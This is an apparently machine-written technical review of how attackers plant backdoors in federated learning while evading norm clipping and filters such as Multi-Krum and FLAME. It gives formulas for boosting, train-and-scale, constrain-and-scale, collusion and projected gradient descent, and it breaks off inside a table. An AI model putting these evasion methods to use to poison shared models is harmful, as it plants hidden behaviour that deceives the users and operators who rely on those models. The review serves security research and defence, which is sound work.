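# Backdoor updates that stay within the clipping bound in federated learning

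## Federated averaging, update clipping and backdoors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread over many devices or organisations. A central server holds the shared model. The participants, called clients, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One of their examples was next-word suggestion on phone keyboards, where the best training data is what people actually type, including their passwords. Google uses federated learning to train models for its Android keyboard, Gboard, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe the newest production system for it in *Toward provably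 private learning from federated data*. Apple also uses the technique for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. An attacker who runs a client can therefore return parameters that carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Clipping, a common precaution that takes little computation, limits the length of each client's update. An attacker who knows the limit can stay within it, so the protection depends on how much damage an update of that length can do.

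### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server holds a global model w, which is just a long list of parameters. The image classifier that Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, attacked has 2.7 million of them. The round then goes like this:

1. The server picks m clients at random and sends each of them w.
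2. Each chosen client i starts from w, makes a few training passes over its own data by gradient descent (many small steps that each reduce the model's error), and ends up with a local model wᵢ.
3. The client sends back its update, Δᵢ = wᵢ − w.
4. The server averages the m updates and adds the average to the global model:

w_new = w + η · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) / m

The factor η is the server learning rate. When η = 1, the old w cancels out and w_new is the average of the local models, which is plain federated averaging. In *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020) wrote the algorithm in terms of updates to show this and to show that η can take other values.

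Averaging the parameters of neural networks may not produce a good network. McMahan, Moore and colleagues found that the average of two digit-recognition networks performed badly when the networks were trained from different random starting points, but had a lower error on the full training set than either network when both started from the same point. Federated averaging relies on this, since every client in a round starts from the same w.

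The formula gives every client equal weight, whereas the original algorithm weights each client by its number of training examples. This difference matters for security, as the arithmetic of the cap will show.

The m clients in a round are usually a small fraction of all clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues drew 10 of 100 clients per round for image classification, and 100 of about 83,000 Reddit users for next-word prediction. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) drew 30 of 3,383 people who had each handwritten some digits. They estimate that a realistic phone deployment would have at least ten million clients and draw 100 to 1,000 per round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divide the sum of the updates by the total number of clients instead of by m, so their η = 1 for images corresponds to 0.1 in the formula above, and their η = 800 for word prediction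 corresponds to roughly 1.

### What a backdoor is

*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviews backdoor attacks that several clients carry out together. It defines a backdoor as a behaviour that the attacker chooses and a trigger activates, while the model keeps its normal accuracy on everything else. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars as birds while still recognising other cars as cars. Sun and colleagues describe a keyboard model that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is".

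In both examples, the attacker doesn't have to do anything after training. Anyone's photo of a green car triggers the backdoor. Other backdoors respond to an artificial mark, such as a small pattern of pixels, which the attacker has to add to each image they want the model to misclassify.

Researchers measure main-task accuracy, which is how often the model is right on ordinary inputs, and backdoor accuracy, which is how often it gives the attacker's output on the chosen inputs. The attacker wants both to be high. This makes a backdoor harder to notice than untargeted poisoning, where the attacker just wants the model to perform badly, since the server's ordinary test scores may not change at all.

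Papers differ in how hard they make it for an attack to succeed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy is high for even one round, because they consider a security hole dangerous even if somebody patches it later. They also arranged the data so that only the attacker held pictures with the backdoor feature. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, so honest training could partly undo the backdoor. This makes the attack harder, and is probably more realistic when the backdoor feature is as common as a green car.

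### What the attacker controls

The usual threat model comes from Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The attacker fully controls one or a few clients, for example phones on which malware has tampered with the learning software. On those clients the attacker chooses the training data and procedure, can overwrite the resulting parameters before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker also receives the current global model whenever the server selects one of these clients. The attacker does not control the server or its averaging rule, and the other clients train as intended.

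Most work on clipping also assumes that the attacker may know the limit. In some designs this is unavoidable. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design in which honest clients shorten their own updates to fit the limit, so every client has to know it.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) separates two ways an attacker can get clients. Fake clients are cheap, since one machine can emulate many phones, but large services such as Gboard have protections against them. Taking over real devices gets around those protections but costs far more. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimates that an attacker who manipulates updates directly could control at most about 0.01% of the clients in a large phone deployment, and one who only corrupts training data about 0.1%. Some published attacks assume 25%,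 which for Gboard, with around a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. The 2021 paper is about untargeted poisoning, but taking over a phone costs the same for a backdoor attack.

The attacker's influence in any given round depends on z, the number of malicious clients among the m that the server selected. If 0.01% of all clients are malicious and the server selects 100 per round, a malicious client appears about once in a hundred rounds. Experiments tend to assume a much higher share. Sun and colleagues' heaviest setting puts one malicious client in every round of 30 clients, which corresponds to 3.3% of the population, more than 300 times the 0.01% estimated for phones. A defence that withstands this setting has passed a harder test than a large phone network is likely to pose.

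In a federation of a few banks or hospitals, every member takes part in every round, and a single bad member makes up a sizeable share of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct manipulation of updates unlikely in that setting, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. However, the averaging formula offers no protection if these institutional safeguards fail.

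### Clipping an update

Plain averaging does not limit the size of a client's update, so a single very large update can ruin the global model. A more careful attacker can scale up a backdoored update just enough for it to survive the averaging, an attack known as model replacement.

Clipping removes the enormous updates. The norm of an update, written ‖Δ‖, is its ordinary Euclidean length: square every entry, add up the squares, take the square root. The server fixes a clipping bound M and replaces each update Δ by

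Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

If the norm is M or less, the denominator is 1 and the update is unchanged. If the norm is larger, the division reduces it to exactly M without changing the update's direction. For example, in a model with two parameters, an update of (3, 4) has norm 5. With M = 2, the server divides the update by 2.5 and gets (1.2, 1.6), which has norm 2 and the same direction.

Clipping began as a privacy measure. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) wanted to guarantee that nobody could tell from a finished model whether a given person's data had gone into it. They clipped each user's update to bound that person's influence, then added enough random noise to hide an influence of that size. *DP-LAC* (2026) still describes these two steps as the core of the standard algorithm for private federated learning. Much weaker noise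 also serves as a defence against backdoors. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues also tried a separate bound for each layer of the network, because updates to different layers can differ greatly in length. Here the bound M always applies to the whole update.

Clipping an honest update distorts what the client learned, so McMahan, Ramage and colleagues would ideally set M above nearly all honest updates. But a higher M requires more noise for privacy and lets an attacker send larger updates without having them clipped.

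A server could also reject updates longer than M instead of clipping them. If an honest client's unusual data produces a long update, rejection discards it, while clipping keeps a shortened version. Rejection also excludes a careless attacker's oversized update, which clipping would shorten to length M and still include. The two rules have the same effect on an attacker who knows M because, as Sun and colleagues point out, such an attacker will always send an update within the bound, and both rules accept that update unchanged.

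All this assumes that the server can measure each update, which it often cannot. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. In the basic scheme in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on random masks that hide their individual updates and cancel when the server adds everything up. Enforcing a bound then requires an extra step in which clients prove that their hidden updates are short enough. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) states that, with such checks in place, malicious clients can affect the sum only by misreporting their inputs within the permitted range.

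### How far a clipped update can move the model

That permitted range has a simple size. Set η = 1 and suppose that z of the m clients are malicious. After clipping, the change in the global model is the sum of the honest updates divided by m, plus the sum of the malicious updates divided by m. Each malicious update has length at most M. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the z malicious updates together have length at most zM. Dividing by m gives the cap:

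the malicious clients move the global model by at most zM/m in one round

They reach the cap when they all send the same update of length M. A server learning rate of η multiplies the cap by η. The cap is measured relative to a round in which those clients return the model unchanged.

With m = 10 clients and a clipping bound of M = 2, one malicious client can move the model by at most 1 × 2 / 10 = 0.2. Without clipping, it could send an update of length 500 and move the model by 50. A move of 0.2 spread evenly over the 2.7 million parameters of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image classifier changes each parameter by about 0.0001.

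The derivation holds only if the server weights clients equally. If it weights them by how many training examples they report, a malicious client can claim a huge dataset and take a larger share of the average than 1/m. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues cap the number of examples that counts for any one user, which prevents this.

The nine honest clients in the example could together move the model by up to 1.8, nine times the attacker's 0.2, but only if their updates all pointed in the same direction. They rarely do, because the clients' data differ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rely on the fact that honest updates start to cancel each other out as the model nears the end of training. The attacker's steady push of 0.2 then meets less opposition than the nine-to-one ratio suggests.

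Clipping limits the length of an update but not its direction, so it treats an honest update of length 2 and a malicious update of length 2 identically. The attacker can choose whichever direction in the 2.7-million-dimensional parameter space best serves the backdoor. The cap limits the distance between two lists of parameters, and that distance doesn't determine how much the model's behaviour changes. A move of 0.2 in one direction might leave every green car classified as a car, while a move of the same length in another direction might cause the model to classify some of them as birds.

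The cap applies to each round separately, so a malicious client that pushes in the same direction in 50 rounds can move the model by a total of 10, minus whatever honest training undoes in between. The number of rounds an attacker gets depends on the share of clients that are malicious. If that share is 0.01% and each round uses 10 clients, a malicious client is selected about once every thousand rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that common image and word-prediction tasks converge in under 10,000 rounds, and that deployed models keep training after convergence. An attacker would therefore get about ten rounds before convergence and could move the model by a total of at most about 2 in that time.

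## Scaling a backdoored model to fit under the bound

A malicious client that only trains on bad data will usually fall well short of the cap derived above. Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out how to reach it. They first attacked a server with no bound, where a single client can overwrite the global model. They then adapted the attack to servers that check an update's length or some other property.

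### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues train on backdoor examples and enlarge the resulting update before sending it. Their baseline attack, which sends the update without enlarging it, works poorly because averaging dilutes the update and honest participants' training soon erases what is left.

Let X be a model that the attacker has trained to do the ordinary task well and also to carry the backdoor. The attacker wants the next global model to be X. In these experiments the server divides the sum of the updates by n, the number of all clients:

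w_new = w + (η/n) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

Suppose the attacker is client m. Setting w_new = X and solving for the attacker's update gives

Δₘ = (n/η) · (X − w) − (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ₋₁)

The attacker can't see the other clients' updates, so the last term is unknown. Bagdasaryan and colleagues drop it, since honest updates mostly cancel once the model is close to convergence. That leaves

Δₘ ≈ β · (X − w), with β = n/η

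This is model replacement, and β is the boost factor. For the image task, n = 100 and η = 1, so β = 100. For word prediction, n is roughly 83,000 and η = 800, so β is also about 100. If the server divides by m instead of n, as in plain federated averaging, then β = m/η, which is only 10 for a round of ten clients with η = 1.

The attacker loses little by dropping the unknown term. If the honest updates don't cancel, the new global model is X plus the step the honest clients would have caused without the attack. Early on, that step is large and overwrites much of the backdoor, so the attack works better later in training.

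With one malicious client in one round, backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% without harming main-task accuracy. The baseline failed completely under the same conditions. When the attack could be repeated over 100 rounds of image training, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker controlling 20%. In 2026, Lian and colleagues repeated a fully boosted attack on CIFAR-10, the same standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with their own training settings. Backdoor accuracy was 90 to 98% after the last boosted update.

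Full replacement isn't always necessary. On word prediction, Bagdasaryan and colleagues got 100% backdoor accuracy at β = 100 and still got high accuracy with smaller factors. A smaller factor makes the update shorter, which matters a lot once the server imposes a bound.

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) describe a similar attack, which they call explicit boosting, in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. Their malicious client trains only on the inputs the attacker wants misclassified and boosts that part of its update, whereas model replacement boosts the whole update. With ten clients, all participating in every round, a boost factor of 10 made the global model confidently label one chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker after three rounds. They also tried accounting for dilution during training, by optimising on an estimate of the averaged model, but found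 this much less effective than multiplying the update at the end.

If the server weights each client by its share of the training data, the boost factor is one divided by that share. A client that can claim half of all the data therefore needs a boost of only 2. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out this weakness in Multi-Metrics, a published defence that screens updates carefully and then weights the accepted ones by the dataset sizes that clients report.

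### What the bound leaves of the boost

A boosted update is long, and a bound on length hits it directly. Full replacement needs an update of length β · ‖X − w‖. Take β = 100 and a clipping bound of M = 2. The update fits only if

‖X − w‖ ≤ 2 / 100 = 0.02

The attacker needs a working backdoored model within 0.02 of the current global model w. If the best backdoored model X is at distance 1, the attacker can scale the update only twofold before it reaches the bound. The server then divides the update by 100, so the global model moves 0.02, which is 2% of the way from w to X.

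The global model moves 0.02 in both cases because 0.02 is the cap for this server. When X is closer, the same move covers a larger share of the distance. In plain federated averaging with ten clients, the boost factor is 10, so the critical distance is 0.2, and the global model moves 20% of the way to an X at distance 1.

Distances near 1 are plausible. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word-prediction model to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and the update had a norm of 53.3 after an 80-fold boost. Before the boost, X was therefore about 0.67 from w, though other backdoors needed larger or smaller distances. With M = 2, the attacker could boost this update about threefold, and a single boosted update would move the global model 3% of the way to X.

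Moving 3% of the way to X doesn't mean 3% backdoor accuracy, and the accuracy at a given point along the line can only be found by experiment. But the bound does prevent an attacker from replacing the model with a single update, unless X is very close. Under a tight bound, the attacker has to find a better direction, find a closer X, or submit more malicious updates.

### Train-and-scale

The simpler adaptation ignores the bound during training. The attacker trains X freely until it has learned both tasks, measures its distance from w, and then picks the boost factor that brings the update exactly to the bound:

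β = M / ‖X − w‖

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this train-and-scale. With M = 2, the attacker multiplies the update by 4 if X is at distance 0.5, and by 0.4 if X is at distance 5. In both cases the scaled update has length M, so the server's clipping does not change it.

If X is farther away than M, clipping would shrink the update by the same amount anyway, so scaling down matters only when the server rejects long updates instead of clipping them. Scaling up matters whether the server clips or rejects long updates, because it never lengthens short ones.

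This remains the standard attack on a norm bound. Fenaux and colleagues use the same formula against a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 by 20 clients. With norm clipping, one malicious client reached 90.49% backdoor accuracy, and main-task accuracy was 87.93%. Without any defence, one malicious client reached 99.62% backdoor accuracy. Their threat model lets the malicious client submit an update every round, so it can reach a backdoored model in many small steps. The attacker can also see all honest updates, but the scaling formula does not use them.

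### Constrain-and-scale

A server can check more than length, and rescaling does not help with every check. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore proposed a more general method, constrain-and-scale, which builds evasion into training. The attacker minimises

α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, measured on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples. L_ano measures how abnormal the model would look to the server's detector. If the detector measures distance, L_ano can be the distance from w. The number α, between 0 and 1, balances the two losses, and a lower α puts more weight on L_ano. The method assumes that the attacker knows which detector the server uses.

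The procedure goes like this:

1. The attacker starts from w and mixes backdoor examples into every training batch. For images, 20 of the 64 examples in a batch carried the backdoor.
2. It trains on the combined loss with a lower learning rate than honest clients use, and reduces the rate further as training goes on. The image attacker started at half the honest rate and cut it tenfold every two passes over the data.
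3. It stops as soon as the loss on the backdoor examples falls below a chosen level, since more training would only carry the model farther from w.
4. It boosts the result and sends it.

The lower learning rate and the early stop both keep X close to w, which leaves more room for boosting. The low rate also helps the backdoor last after the attack, though for images it caused backdoor accuracy to drop soon after the attack and then recover by itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that X was in a small region of backdoored models, and that training by honest participants first pushed the global model out of that region and later into a wider one where the backdoor also worked.

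They found that the cruder method, training freely and then rescaling, works better against a pure norm check. Both methods end with an update of length M, so the updates can differ only in direction. Free training makes large changes to the parameters that matter most for the backdoor, and rescaling keeps those changes in proportion. A distance penalty discourages these large changes during training, even though the final rescaling could have shortened the update anyway.

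Another check compares the directions of the submitted updates rather than their sizes. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This check is poor at detecting a single attacker, because honest updates were already almost at right angles to each other and one more odd direction did not stand out. Boosting the malicious update doesn't make it easier to detect this way, since boosting leaves its direction unchanged.

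Comparing each submitted model with w works better. A long update at right angles to w increases the angle between the submitted model and w, and boosting increases it further. With train-and-scale, the attacker can reduce this angle only by boosting less, which lowers backdoor accuracy. With constrain-and-scale, the attacker can add 1 minus the cosine similarity to L_ano to seek a backdoored model with a smaller angle to w before boosting. In the word-prediction tests, constrain-and-scale reached higher backdoor accuracy than train-and-scale while keeping the similarity to w high.

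Papers do not use these two names consistently. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) follows the original usage, but *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Krauß, König and colleagues, 2024) swaps the names and calls the penalty method train-and-scale.

### A penalty is not a guarantee

The combined loss penalises the model for exceeding the server's limit but does not guarantee that it stays within it. The attacker's optimiser will still exceed the limit if doing so improves the backdoor enough to outweigh the penalty.

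As a toy example, suppose that the classification loss at distance d from w is (1 − d)², so the model has learned none of the backdoor at w and all of it at distance 1. Let the penalty be d². The combined loss is then α(1 − d)² + (1 − α)d², and its minimum is at d = α, which doesn't depend on the bound M. With α = 0.5, the model ends up at distance 0.5, and a boost of 100 produces an update of length 50. To keep the update within M = 2 at the same boost, the attacker would have to lower α to 0.02. The classification loss would then still be 96% of its value at w, so the model would have hardly learned the backdoor.

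Defenders aim for this situation. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* calls it an adversarial dilemma, in which the attacker cannot do well on both parts of the loss at once.

Krauß and colleagues make the objection in general terms. Dividing the combined loss by α gives L_class + ((1 − α)/α) · L_ano, which is one step of the penalty method, a standard way to minimise a function under constraints. The full method repeats this step, increasing the penalty each time, until the constraints hold. Constrain-and-scale takes only one step with a fixed weight, so the attacker has to find α by trial and error and may not find a satisfactory value. A fixed weight is also better suited to reaching a target value than to staying within a range, although most detectors accept a range.

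Their replacement, AutoAdapt, adjusts the weights during training by the augmented Lagrangian method, which gives each constraint its own multiplier and raises it while the constraint is violated. They report that this makes testing a defence 15 times faster because it removes the search for α. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026) uses a similar scheme with explicit limits on both distance and cosine similarity, but its attack degrades a language model's general performance and doesn't plant a backdoor.

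If a published defence survives constrain-and-scale at one value of α, that value may have been a poor choice for the attack, which limits how far the result can be trusted. This is less of a problem for a plain norm bound, because the attacker can always rescale the finished update to length M or use projected training to keep the model inside the bound throughout. Rescaling cannot fix a violated cosine similarity limit in the same exact way.

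### Splitting the update among colluding clients

An attacker with several clients in the same round can split the boost among them. If z clients each send the same update of length M, each passes the norm check, and the boost each needs for full replacement falls from β to β/z. In the example with β = 100 and M = 2, five colluding clients need only a 20-fold boost each, so X can be 0.1 away from w instead of 0.02. If X is at distance 1, the five clients move w 10% of the way to X in one round.

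Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on word prediction. With 5 malicious clients in a round of 100, the malicious updates had ordinary-looking norms and the global model reached 50% backdoor accuracy. For some trigger sentences, the backdoored model was almost the same as the global model, while for others averaging destroyed part of the backdoor before accuracy could reach 100%.

Splitting also helps against a server that tests each submitted model on ordinary data. Heavy boosting can spoil a model's main-task accuracy, but five lightly boosted models looked normal. On images the attacker hardly needed this precaution, because honest clients also submitted inaccurate models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds of honest training from a global model with 91% accuracy, and 28 of the 100 honest clients at some point submitted a model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. A server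 that rejected such models would lose a good deal of honest data.

Getting five attackers into one round of 100 clients is difficult, though. If 1% of all clients are malicious, random selection produces five or more of them in about one round in 300. At the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, it would happen about once in a trillion rounds. Splitting is therefore a serious concern for a small federation in which several members collude, but hardly a concern for a large phone network.

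Identical updates are also easy to notice if the server can see them individually. One defence discards updates that resemble each other too closely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that colluders can evade it by splitting their combined update into pieces at right angles to each other, one per client. However, by Pythagoras, z such pieces of length M add up to a vector of length √z · M, whereas identical updates would add up to z · M. Five colluders can then push the model only about 2.2 times as far as one client could.

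Newer collusion schemes rely on the same sum. Lian and colleagues describe one that perturbs the malicious updates to shrink each one's norm while keeping their sum unchanged. The sum still can't exceed zM, but the method shows why a server that checks only individual updates can miss an attack that is visible in the aggregate.

The number of attackers matters even when none of them boosts its update. Lian and colleagues compared one malicious client with four or fourteen among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The larger groups raised backdoor accuracy by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and model. Earlier work had credited much of this gain to splitting the trigger, so that each malicious client trains on one piece of a pixel pattern. Splitting the trigger this way made much less difference when the number of attackers was held fixed.

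### When the server hides the bound

All of these calculations use M, but keeping it secret gives a server limited protection. M has to be near the upper end of honest norms, and an attacker can estimate those norms by training a few honest models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that such an estimate could be close to the real limit without triggering the detector. Under clipping, guessing too high does not hurt the attacker, because the server trims the update to M.

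### Imitating an honest update

Newer attacks also rely on training honest models for comparison. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) presents one called SoDa. Its backdoor inputs are images unrelated to the main task, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Training on these images pushes a model far from those that honest clients produce, so a plain version of the attack is easy to filter out.

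SoDa first trains a clean reference model on the client's own data. It then trains the malicious model, adding the squared distance from the reference and 1 minus the cosine similarity to it as penalties to the classification loss. Unlike constrain-and-scale, SoDa computes both penalties against this reference instead of w, and it does not boost the result.

The choice of reference affects whether a malicious update fits under a norm bound. If the malicious model is within a distance e of the reference, its update can be at most e longer than the reference update. A bound loose enough for honest clients will then usually admit the malicious update. Xu and colleagues also tried using the current global model as the reference, which takes less computation. On CIFAR-10 this failed against both filters they tested it on, with backdoor accuracy below 10%, but it succeeded on the harder CIFAR-100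 dataset.

With 4 of 20 clients malicious, the full attack reached 99.03% backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging. It was also tested against eight defences, none of which is a plain fixed clipping bound. Backdoor accuracy was over 99% under seven of them and 66.92% under the eighth, RFA, which replaces the average with a kind of median.

Xu and colleagues also removed the penalties one at a time and counted how many malicious updates got past two filters, Multi-Krum and FLAME. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to their neighbours by Euclidean distance. FLAME groups updates by cosine similarity and discards the outliers.

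| Penalties used in training (CIFAR-10) | Malicious updates accepted by Multi-Krum | Malicious updates accepted by FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50% | 4.50% |
| Distance only | 61.75% | 20.75% |
| Direction only | 29.00% | 71.75% |
| Both (SoDa) | 60.50% | 63.25% |

An attacker can evade each filter with the penalty that matches what the filter measures, and adding the other penalty doesn't help against that filter. The attacker needs both only when the defence is unknown, which is SoDa's assumption. Plain boosting did worst, with both filters rejecting every boosted update on both datasets. It is hard to explain why cutting the weight of the direction penalty a thousandfold barely changed how much FLAME let through (62.75%), while removing the penalty reduced it to 20.75%.

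SoDa's success also depends on how much honest clients' data differs. In a test with 100 clients whose data all came from the same mixture, the two filters held backdoor accuracy to about 10% or less. When the clients' data differed, backdoor accuracy returned to almost 100%, because honest updates varied more and malicious ones were harder to tell apart from them.

The attack hides only the quantities that appear in its loss. BNGuard, a defence by Xu and colleagues, uses quantities that the loss leaves out. Many image networks contain normalisation layers that record the average and spread of the signals passing through them, and foreign images shift these records. BNGuard groups clients by the records in the first such layer and drops the smaller group. With BNGuard, backdoor accuracy averaged 7.79% on CIFAR-10 and 0.04% on CIFAR-100 across three levels of difference between clients' data.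 The defence requires access to each client's model, so it does not work with basic secure aggregation, and nobody has yet shown how well it works against an attacker who adds those records to the loss.

Constrain-and-scale is still used as a baseline. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) introduced a new attack and compared it with constrain-and-scale and plain boosting, using 3 malicious clients among the 10 in each round. Krum, from which Multi-Krum is derived, keeps only one update per round, the one closest to its neighbours. Since Krum doesn't average updates, a malicious update isn't diluted, and the attacker gains nothing by boosting it. Plain boosting ended at 7.91% backdoor accuracy under Krum and 5.35% under Multi-Krum, while constrain-and-scale ended at 75.99% and 99.54%.

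The 75.99% overstates the success of constrain-and-scale in one respect, because main-task accuracy had fallen to 71.31%, low enough for a server to notice. It also understates the older method's performance, because it measures only the last round, and under Krum the global model can change abruptly from one round to the next. Constrain-and-scale was above 90% backdoor accuracy in 24 of the 100 rounds, compared with 63 for the new attack.

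The new attack separates the two goals that constrain-and-scale combines. It first trains the backdoor with no penalty. It then pulls the update towards a set of clean reference updates that the attacker has trained locally, and finally rescales it to a typical honest norm. When Subramanian and colleagues merged the two stages into one loss, average backdoor accuracy fell slightly, from 88.07% to 84.87%, but main-task accuracy became far less stable. Once the backdoor was established, main-task accuracy was below 75% in 22 rounds, compared with 3 when the stages were separate, and it fell as low as 27%. The penalties and the backdoor seem to interfere with each other when the attacker trains on both from the start. The separate stages also have a weakness, because the reference updates come from the attacker's data and are a poor guide if honest clients have very different data.

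## Training inside the norm ball with projected gradient descent

Rescaling a finished update makes it fit the clipping bound, but the attacker then sends a model it never evaluated during training. The backdoor worked at X but may not work well enough closer to w. Projected gradient descent, a standard way to minimise a function under a constraint, keeps the model within the bound throughout training. Sun and colleagues (2019) proposed it as an attack on norm clipping, and *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan et al., 2020) tested two variants of it on more tasks. *TrojanDam* (Dai, Li et al., 2025) still describes it as the way to get past clipping.

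### The algorithm

The models within distance δ of the global model w form a ball centred on w. The attacker picks δ so that the server will accept the update from any model in the ball, and then trains like this:

1. Start from x = w.
2. Take one or more gradient steps on a mix of clean and backdoor examples.
3. Measure ‖x − w‖. If it is greater than δ, replace x by w + δ · (x − w) / ‖x − w‖.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops improving, and finish on step 3.
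5. Submit x, or boost its update first.

Step 3 projects x onto the ball by moving it straight towards w until it reaches the surface, at the nearest allowed point. The arithmetic is the same as clipping with a bound of δ, but the attacker applies it to its own model and then continues training.

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows what the attacker gains by carrying on. Put w at (0, 0), set δ = 1, and let the loss on the attacker's data be

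(a − 3)² + 16(b − 1)²

The loss is 25 at w and falls to 0 at (3, 1), about 3.2 away. An attacker who trains freely reaches (3, 1), rescales to (0.95, 0.32), and gets a loss of 11.7. But the best point in the ball is (0.6, 0.8), where the loss is 6.4. An error in b adds 16 times as much to the loss as an equal error in a, so a short update should mostly correct b, but rescaling keeps the direction of (3, 1), which mostly corrects a.

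Projected gradient descent finds the better point. With a step size of 0.03, the first step goes to (0.18, 0.96), which is inside the ball. The second step leaves the ball, and the projection moves the model back onto the surface at (0.33, 0.94). The third step, after projection, ends at (0.44, 0.90). The model keeps moving along the surface until it reaches (0.6, 0.8), where each gradient step points straight out of the ball and the projection undoes it.

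How much projected gradient descent helps depends on the loss. If errors in a and b raised the loss equally, the straight line to the free minimum would also be the best direction for a short update, and rescaling would work just as well. The loss of a real neural network is not convex, so the attacker is guaranteed to find a model in the ball, but not the best one.

Projection also lets the attacker train for as many steps as it has time for. Wang and colleagues point out that a malicious client that trains much longer than honest clients would normally drift far from w, which makes clipping effective. Constrain-and-scale limited this drift with a low learning rate and early stopping.

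### Compared with a penalty

A penalty on distance can reach the same point, but only if the attacker weights it correctly. If the attacker adds λ(a² + b²) to the loss in the example, the minimum is exactly (0.6, 0.8) when λ = 4. With λ = 1 it is at distance 1.77, outside the ball, and with λ = 10 it is at distance 0.67, leaving a third of the allowance unused. The right λ depends on the shape of the loss, which changes as the global model changes, whereas projection requires only the radius.

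Penalties are still useful where projection is difficult. Moving a model to the nearest point of a norm ball takes one line of arithmetic, but there may be no such formula for finding the nearest model that passes a detector combining several measurements. This may be why attacks on more elaborate defences, such as Xu and colleagues' SoDa, still put their constraints in the loss.

### Optimising the landing point or the submitted model

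Sun and colleagues project the update to a norm of at most M/β, where β is the boost factor, and multiply it by β after training. The boosted update has a norm of at most M, so the server does not shorten it. Averaging cancels the boost, so the new global model would be x, the model the attacker trained before boosting, if the honest updates summed to zero. Training therefore optimises the model that people will use.

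Their experiments had 30 clients per round and a server learning rate of 1. With equal weights, this gives β = 30:

- a bound of 3 gives a radius of 0.1
- a bound of 5 gives a radius of 0.17
- a bound of 10 gives a radius of 0.33

These radii equal M/m, the cap on how far one malicious client can move the global model in a round. The ball therefore contains exactly the models the attacker could reach if the honest updates cancelled out, and training searches among them. The ball is small compared with honest updates. In most rounds, 90% of those had norms below 2, so an honest client's local model might move by 1 or 2, while the attacker had to fit a backdoor within 0.1. Sun and colleagues assume that several attackers in the same round would split the boosted update evenly, which widens the ball. Two attackers facing a bound of 3 could search within a radius of 0.2.

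Wang and colleagues tested this variant and a simpler one, in which the attacker projects to the full bound M and submits x without boosting. The simpler variant optimises the submitted model, but only the averaged global model is used. With ten equally weighted clients and a radius of 2, the submitted model can be 2 away from w, but averaging moves the global model only 0.2 towards it. The attacker doesn't test during training whether the backdoor works at 0.2, so the simpler variant has the same gap as rescaling at the end.

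The two variants differ only in the attacker's guess, g, at the boost factor. In both, the attacker projects to a radius of M/g and then boosts by g, so the update has length at most M whatever the guess. Setting g = β gives the method of Sun and colleagues, and g = 1 gives the unboosted variant. The guess only sets the distance from w at which the attacker tests the backdoor while training. A wrong guess doesn't get the update clipped, but the attacker then optimises the backdoor at the wrong distance from w.

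In the two-parameter example, with ten clients and a bound of 1, the unboosted attacker submits (0.6, 0.8), which moves the global model to (0.06, 0.08), where the loss is 22.2. The boosted attacker searches a ball of radius 0.1 and moves the global model to (0.02, 0.10), where the loss is 21.9. The loss starts at 25, so it drops by 3.1 with boosting and 2.8 without. The difference is modest, and the comparison assumes that the attacker cares only about the current round. An attacker who expects to take part many times may not mind aiming for a more distant model, since repeated updates towards it could eventually bring the global model there.

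### Radii and schedules in practice

Wang and colleagues chose different radii for each task. On CIFAR-10, with a clipping bound of 2, they used a radius of 2 without boosting and 0.1 with it. The table also lists their settings for recognizing handwritten digits and for classifying tweets as positive or negative. The last column gives the boost that would scale an update at the smaller radius to exactly the clipping bound.

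| Task | Clients per round | Bound M | Radius, no boost | Radius before boosting | Boost that reaches M |
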